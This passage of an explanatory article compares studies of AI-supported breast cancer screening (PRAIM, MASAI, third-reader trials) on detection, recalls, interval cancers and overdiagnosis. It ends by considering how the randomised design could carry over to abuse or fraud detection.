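| Recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Biopsied | 10.4 | 9.6 | 64.5% | 59.2% |

The programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

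Without AI, the consensus conference clears about 69% of the healthy women it discusses, and the further imaging clears about 88% of the healthy women who reach it. The difference is probably partly because the conference mostly re-examines the same mammograms, while an ultrasound scan provides new evidence. The table includes only cancers that the programme eventually found, so it can't show how many cancers either step wrongly cleared.

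The AI system, Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" that showed an alert only after the radiologist had read the images and judged them unsuspicious. Withholding the alert until after the reading limits automation bias.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, a PPV of 38% at recall. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

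The "normal" tag was also informative. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer, a PPV of 1%. These women accounted for a sixth of the group's recalls but only about one in 80 of its cancers.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists decided case by case whether to open the AI software, so examinations were not assigned at random. They could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, more of the suspicious examinations were in the group without AI.

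The unadjusted results look quite different from the adjusted ones.

| | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| PPV of biopsy | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

Before adjustment, both PPVs were lower with AI. The AI group had more recalls despite its larger share of "normal" examinations, probably because the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled the most women.

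To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the probability that each examination would be read with AI, given its readers and its tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. This method replaced the analysis they had originally planned, because they had not foreseen how radiologists would behave.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it covers only the readers and the "normal" tag. The study would understate the benefit of AI if radiologists avoided the software for the most worrying images among those without the tag, and overstate it if they chose the software on days when they had more time. When a placebo replaced the AI, the analysis correctly found almost no effect (0.8%). However, the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias as large as half the reported benefit. The authors'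 affiliations include Vara, which makes the AI.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southern Sweden avoided this problem. After a woman's mammograms had been taken, a computer randomly assigned her examination to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they could not move a case between groups. They even rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), describe the AI-supported procedure:

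1. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without the AI's marks on suspicious areas and then with them.
4. The software singled out the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.
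5. Radiologists made every decision to recall and could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score. They expected radiologists to become more cautious about recalling women with low scores, which would reduce false positives, and more willing to recall women with high scores, which would reduce misses. In signal detection terms, they wanted each radiologist's threshold for recall to fall as the probability of cancer rose.

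The scores separated the women very well. The counts come from the interim analysis, which also included 306 women without a score.

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Cancer was about twelve times as common among women with a score of 10 as among all women in the group. Radiologists recalled 416 women with that score, of whom 208 (50%) had cancer. They also recalled 440 women with lower scores, of whom 36 (8%) had cancer.

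Lång and colleagues did the interim analysis after 80,033 women had joined, to check that single reading was not missing a dangerous number of cancers. They would have considered stopping the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. It was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the PPV of recall was 28.3% with AI and 24.8% without. Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings with AI, or about 740 fewer hours of work at 50 readings an hour.

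Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the detection results for all participants in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results for missed cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, which the Lancet published in January 2026. The trial randomised 105,934 women, of whom the researchers excluded 19.

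| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

By now the higher detection rate was clearly statistically significant. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so only about seven more healthy women had to come back.

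The comparison was with double reading as practised in this region, where the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment. Two radiologists reading independently, as in Germany, might have performed better. The PPVs from the two countries are also not comparable, because even without AI the German sites recalled almost twice as large a share of women as the Swedish sites, which lowers the PPV whatever software the radiologists use.

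### Interval cancers

An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. MASAI also counted cancers found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Interval cancers reveal misses that the PPV of recall does not, because the PPV covers only recalled women. In MASAI's control group, follow-up showed that screening had missed 93 cancers, about a quarter of the 355 found in total. Interval cancers are also less affected by verification bias, because doctors diagnose them regardless of how radiologists or the AI judged the mammogram.

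Counting interval cancers can both overstate and understate the number of cancers that readers missed. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so no reader could have seen them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers were already highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, which would be 19 to 28 of the control group's 93. Other cancers were visible at screening but grow so slowly that nobody diagnoses them within two years, so they are not counted as misses. Both problems affect the two groups alike, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either group's sensitivity.

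There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned a *non-inferiority* test in which they would accept up to 20% more interval cancers because the AI saves so much work. The trial passed because the top of the confidence interval, 18% more, is below that limit. This is good evidence that AI-supported reading does not miss many more cancers, but only weak evidence that it misses fewer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the Lancet's announcement, nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues reported these numbers only descriptively.

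A high AI score prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist acts on it, and in the interim analysis radiologists recalled just one in seven women with a score of 10. That may explain why the drop in interval cancers was not larger, even though the same version of the AI gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10 in earlier studies of stored images. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that Google's system detected 25% of interval cancers among women screened in 2015 and 2016. This result also needs caution, because it came from stored images and no radiologist had to decide at the time whether to believe the system.

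### The AI as a third reader

A third arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,356 women at six sites of one German screening unit, using essentially the same software as MASAI. The two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination the AI scored 10 went to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had considered it normal.

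| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | Added by the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussed at consensus | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
| Recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |
| PPV at consensus | 7.5% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| PPV at recall | 15.2% | 13.7% | 6.7% |

The AI increased cancer detection by 9.5%, but 139 more healthy women were recalled and the consensus conference had 61% more cases to discuss. About one in 15 of the extra women recalled had cancer. This PPV among the added cases matters more than the overall PPV, as it does with extra referrals to the police.

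MASAI's extra recalls seem far more productive, but its figures of 76 more cancers and 83 more recalls are net. A third reader can only add cases to the consensus conference, whereas MASAI's procedure could also prevent recalls, because most women had one reader instead of two and that reader knew when the risk was low. The women, radiologists and national practices also differed, so the two studies can't show exactly how much of the difference comes from the design.

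Keeping the AI separate lets us compare the cancers it found with those the radiologists found. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four "triple-negative" ones, which tend to be aggressive. The radiologists and the AI therefore seem to make partly different mistakes, though the numbers are small. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women long enough to count interval cancers, so the 115 cancers include only those that at least one reader found. If all three readers missed others, the AI's apparent sensitivity of 89% is too high.

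An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several combinations of radiologists and AI on the same women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, two radiologists with AI found 269, and AI alone found 246 (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*). Replacing one radiologist with AI therefore achieved more than half the gain of adding AI to both, and it reduced the workload instead of increasing it.

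### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that harms her without any benefit. A biopsy shows whether cells are cancerous but not whether the cancer would ever have caused symptoms, so an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a true positive in the PPV.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. In PRAIM, the AI group had one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of that. The PPV of recall rises from 14.9% to 17.9% if all cancers count, but from 12.5% to 13.9% if only invasive cancers do. The AI group also had more invasive cancers of the lowest grade and fewer of the highest.

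The extra cancers found in MASAI look more worth detecting. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. About half of the in situ cancers were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. After the interim results in 2023, one expert told the Science Media Centre that a similar mix of grades and types in both groups would reduce fears of overdiagnosis. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel interprets the small invasive cancers in the later results as a sign of real benefit.

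Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Any excess not due to chance must be cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later, which may be worth finding early, or cancers that would never have surfaced (overdiagnosis). The next screening rounds can help distinguish these explanations, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find, while overdiagnosis would not.

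The same uncertainty affects the reported sensitivity, which is the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%, only because screening found more cancers. The value of most of the improvement therefore depends on whether the extra cancers were worth finding.

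### Deaths, other products and other countries

Screening is meant to prevent deaths, but none of these studies measured deaths. Detecting more cancers does not guarantee fewer deaths or even fewer interval cancers. Lång and colleagues note that digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. Older computer-aided detection found more in situ cancers but not more invasive ones, and it increased false positives.

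MASAI tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine, and all readings took place at one centre. Fifteen of its 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial did not assess cost-effectiveness or record the women's ethnicity. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with the same product in Denmark, the PPV of recall rose from 22.6% to 33.6% and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, though that comparison was not randomised. The evidence on other products includes PRAIM, which tested Vara, and a Scottish evaluation of Mia, which covered the routine screening of 10,889 women and is described in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases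 cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) cautiously support using AI in screening. They think the best way to use it is unknown, and they want every programme that adopts it to monitor recalls, biopsies and detection. MASAI's final result came out after they wrote, but it does not compare ways of using AI. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

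### Applying the design to other kinds of monitoring

An AI company or benefits office could copy MASAI's most important feature by randomly assigning cases to two pipelines, but it would need a much larger trial. In the running example, one case in 10,000 is real, so each group would need about 3.5 million cases to contain as many real ones as MASAI's control group. The groups can also affect each other in a way that patients do not, because a user banned by one pipeline may open a new account that falls into the other group.

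A harder problem is that abuse cases have no equivalent of a biopsy. If reviewers who see the detector's score confirm more cases as abuse than reviewers who don't, they may have recognised more abuse, or the score may have led them to call innocent cases abuse. To find out, the organisation would have to give a sample of cases from both groups to investigators who know neither the group nor the score. Misses are also less likely to be discovered later. A tumour that screening overlooked usually grows until a doctor finds it, but successful fraud may never be discovered, and no registry records the threats that a monitor missed.

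Another difference is that people who want to avoid a detector may learn what it looks for, which tumours can't do. In MASAI's interim analysis, 15% of the cancers found were in examinations that only one radiologist read. If half of the cancers that scored 10 had instead received low-risk scores, that share would have been 57%, assuming the single reader still found them all. An organisation that gives low-scoring cases less scrutiny should therefore keep sending a random sample of them through the full review, and repeat the comparison when people's behaviour or the detector changes.
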